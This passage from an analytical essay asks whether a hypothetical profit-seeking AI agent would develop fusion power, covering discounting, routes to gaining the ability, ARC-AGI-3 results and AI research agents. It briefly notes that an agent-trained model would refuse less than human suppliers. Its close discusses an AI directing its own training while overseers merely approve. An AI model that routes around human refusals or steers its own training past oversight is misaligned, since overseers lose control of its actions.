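*S* / (*r*(1 + *r*)^*T*)

today. If the plant would save $5 million a year, starting in 15 years, and *r* is 10%, the savings are worth $50 million on the day the plant opens. Fifteen years of discounting divide that by about 4.2, which leaves $12 million. By comparison, Becker reports that Helion had raised over $1 billion by 2025 and had missed its 2024 target for demonstrating net electricity. If System C is any good at business, it won't start a reactor programme to gain $12 million.

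With savings of $50 billion a year, the same formula gives about $120 billion. That could justify a large programme even if it had only a one in ten chance of success, since the expected gain would still be $12 billion. The discount rate matters a great deal too:

| Yearly saving | Value today at 5% | Value today at 10% | Value today at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $48 million | $12 million | $4 million |
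| $150 million | $1.4 billion | $359 million | $123 million |
| $50 billion | $481 billion | $120 billion | $41 billion |

The middle row shows the company that could halve its $300 million energy bill. Even that saving wouldn't cover what Helion has raised, except at the lowest rate.

Fifteen years may also be optimistic. Most fusion companies promise power on the grid in about ten years or less. Alberto Loarte, head of science at ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, told Becker that fusion experiments have taken 10 to 15 years after starting up to approach their best performance, and the companies' timelines don't include this period. If the plant opened in 25 years, the $120 billion would shrink to $46 billion.

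The gain is smaller still if somebody else would build fusion plants anyway. Suppose System C's programme would succeed in 15 years and a rival's in 20, after which everyone could buy equally cheap power. The company would gain only five years of savings. At $50 billion a year, those savings would have a present value of $45 billion. Most companies would do better to wait for someone else to build the plants.

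Whether the agent would pursue fusion can depend entirely on its time horizon. An agent judged on profit over the next ten years would gain nothing from a plant that opens in 15. If the objective is total profit with no discount rate and no end date, a permanent saving of any size has infinite value, so even saving $5 million a year would seem to justify a reactor. Someone could write such an objective by accident. But it would also give infinite value to better insulation, so it wouldn't favor fusion in particular.

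### Four routes to the ability

Studying would take fewer resources than any other route. System C would need access to the literature and somewhere to keep what it learns, in its notes or its parameters. But it can't read what companies keep secret. Helion has published so little about how its machine works that Becker found no expert willing to comment on whether the design was plausible. And nobody has yet made some of the necessary measurements, such as those of walls after years in a working plant.

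To get them, System C would have to run experiments, which requires apparatus, permission, and people or robots. Becker notes that no facility exists for testing whether materials can withstand continuous exposure to neutrons inside a reactor, so System C might have to pay for one before it could begin. One success may not be enough. The National Ignition Facility first achieved ignition in 2022 and had repeated it only five times by May 2025. Tammy Ma, one of its lead scientists, says this is why she disagrees with people who call fusion just an engineering problem.

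A third route is to train or buy a specialised model, like the networks that learned to control plasmas. System C wouldn't need to control a plasma itself, but it would have to choose suitable data or a simulator, write a reward, and judge whether the result worked. Current agents can already do much of this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists projects in which agents beat human experts at improving small language models, where a program could score every attempt. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention it.

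According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released with that rating. So a near-future System C may be able to train specialised models with little help. Gaps in the data, especially on neutron damage, would still limit those models.

The last route is to pay someone else for the power. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy fusion power from Helion by 2028 at competitive market rates. Microsoft doesn't need to know how to build a reactor to get the electricity, and System C wouldn't either. But the contract provides power only if Helion delivers. Its technology has had little testing, and Becker found it hard to believe that the company would succeed on its own timetable.

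System C could also buy a fusion company or hire its engineers, but money might not speed things up much. Almost every fusion company has problems with supply chains and training enough workers. Ma thinks a worldwide effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could bring fusion to the grid sooner, but one company would probably struggle to pay for that.

Paying others to develop fusion requires the fewest scientific skills, so a profit-seeking agent would probably try it first. But suppliers can turn down orders and engineers can resign, while a specialised model that the agent trained itself would be much less likely to refuse.

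### Learning a game without the rules

Any route that involves learning requires System C to handle tasks that nobody trained it on. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test this ability and released it in March 2026. The test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning.

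The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on ideas that nearly all people have, such as that objects persist and things fall or bounce, so having read many physics papers helps little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed on first sight.

To score a level, a program divides the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that took 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that took 40 scores about 6%. An AI that wins by trying everything therefore gets very little credit.

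When the test was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. All three scores are on games that the foundation keeps private.

Astra also scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, the software that passes information between a model and a game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories to fit. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two changes. Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness, where, according to The Decoder, it lost its reasoning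 after every action. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out each provider's special settings to keep comparisons fair.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference to the software. This is a fair reason not to compare 99.9% with other models' standard scores. But preserving a model's reasoning doesn't tell it the rules of any game, so the model still had to work them out.

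The effect of memory is very relevant to System C. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the other harness. So a model can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world without changing its parameters, provided it has somewhere to keep its reasoning. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

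A harness can also encourage this way of working. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% this way. The researchers reported this result themselves, used the public games, which are easier, and kept the better of two scores on games that had gone badly. Still, System C would have to do a larger version of this with a reactor, building a simulator from observations and correcting it when it was wrong.

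In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but that users were complaining of failures elsewhere. The earlier Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, so the new score might be a big improvement or hardly any.

Some of the rise since March may come from practice on similar games rather than a better general ability to learn. The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible factor in Opus 5's gain, which Anthropic hasn't explained. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests. In one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used a numbering system for colours that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder, but a developer could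 still train a model on millions of invented games.

Even if the gain is entirely real, the games are much easier to learn from than fusion. Most take a person a few minutes, and the player sees the result of each action immediately, whereas a reactor wall may not fail until years after someone chose the steel. "Learning" can also mean different things. *PotARCin* (2026), which studies the first ARC test, points out that "skill acquisition" there means working out a rule within one task, not learning that continues over many tasks. An agent could be excellent at working out such rules and still be unable to learn a new discipline over five years.

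### Research with no answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to this. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for computing, and web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

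The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of processor time. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

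The agents' main problem was poor judgement. They started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small tests on unsuitable data. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after about five hours. Other AI systems reviewed the agents' work and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

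Giving up this quickly would seriously hinder fusion research. Suppose a small test has a 50% chance of detecting that a good idea works. A researcher who drops every idea after one failed test throws away half of the good ones. If the researcher drops an idea only after it fails three independent tests, the loss falls to one in eight. But three tests of a wall material could take six years, so System C would need a way to judge when another test was worth the wait.

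Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Neither model is as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so these particular failures may not last. One agent also found that training a model only on the *style* of misaligned answers didn't make it broadly misaligned. This result interested the original authors and adds usefully to research on emergent misalignment.

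There is weaker evidence that agents struggle more when they have to choose their own methods. ASI-Bench consists of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, which agents attempt with different amounts of guidance. Their average score was about 51 out of 100 when they were told the full method, but 27 when they got only the objective and the data. These figures come from a press release by Unizen AI, a company promoting its own results on the benchmark, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, agents that know the goal still do much worse without the method, even on tasks small enough for a benchmark.

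### Proofs and apparatus

AI systems have done better in mathematics. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. thezvi mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is reportedly written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Claims like that are often wrong, but other people can run the checker on a complete Lean proof. If it passes, the main thing left to examine is whether the formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis.

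No such check exists for a reactor wall. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas and one of them works. If a computer can check an idea in a minute, the agent will find the good one within 17 hours. The neutron source from the alloy example tests 50 samples every two years, so testing all 1,000 would take 40 years. If the agent had the money, it could build 20 neutron sources and finish in two years, but the extra sources wouldn't help if each experiment depended on the result of the last.

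*ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for current reasoning models to automate a field: the underlying model must know enough about the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics with a proof checker meets both. Controlling a simulated plasma comes close. Work on neutron damage doesn't meet the second condition and only partly meets the first.

The first condition now looks less strict than it did when the foundation wrote this, because Astra later did well at games it presumably knew nothing about. The second condition has held up better, since the games show when a level is complete. A system that could make steady progress without such clear feedback would be a much stronger candidate for learning fusion engineering.

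### Learning while doing science

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that an AI can't do large-scale new science with only what it learned in its initial training. Some of the necessary facts and skills haven't been discovered or developed yet, so they can't be in the training data. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations.

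Discoveries also build on each other. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve cells carry electrical signals after biologists noticed that some squid have nerve fibres unusually large enough to put electrodes inside. Nobody could have planned their experiments without knowing about the squid. On this argument, an AI doing such work has to learn as it goes, and it has to choose what to learn itself, because waiting for people to notice each gap in its knowledge would slow it down too much.

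The argument is convincing about what a successful System C would have to do, at least if fusion requires a lot of new science. It doesn't show that anyone will build such a system.

People in the field disagree about how much new science fusion needs. Brandon Sorbom, the chief science officer of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, told Becker that SPARC uses "literally the exact same physics as ITER", with newer technology that makes the machine smaller. If most of what remains is engineering with known methods, System C could get further by combining existing knowledge. Ma thinks the science isn't solved, in which case existing knowledge would get System C less far. Her evidence comes from laser fusion, so both could be right about their own machines.

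The claim that human direction would slow the work too much is weaker for fusion than for mathematics. If people spend a week deciding what System C should learn after each two-year exposure, they lengthen the work by about 1%. A company would lose little time by keeping people involved, at least in the parts of the project that depend on slow experiments.

That only helps if the people understand the decisions. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* also considers an AI that tells its overseers what it should be trained on next. If they simply agree, the AI is still directing its own learning, although they might block something obviously harmful. A supermarket chain with no plasma physicists would have little choice but to agree.
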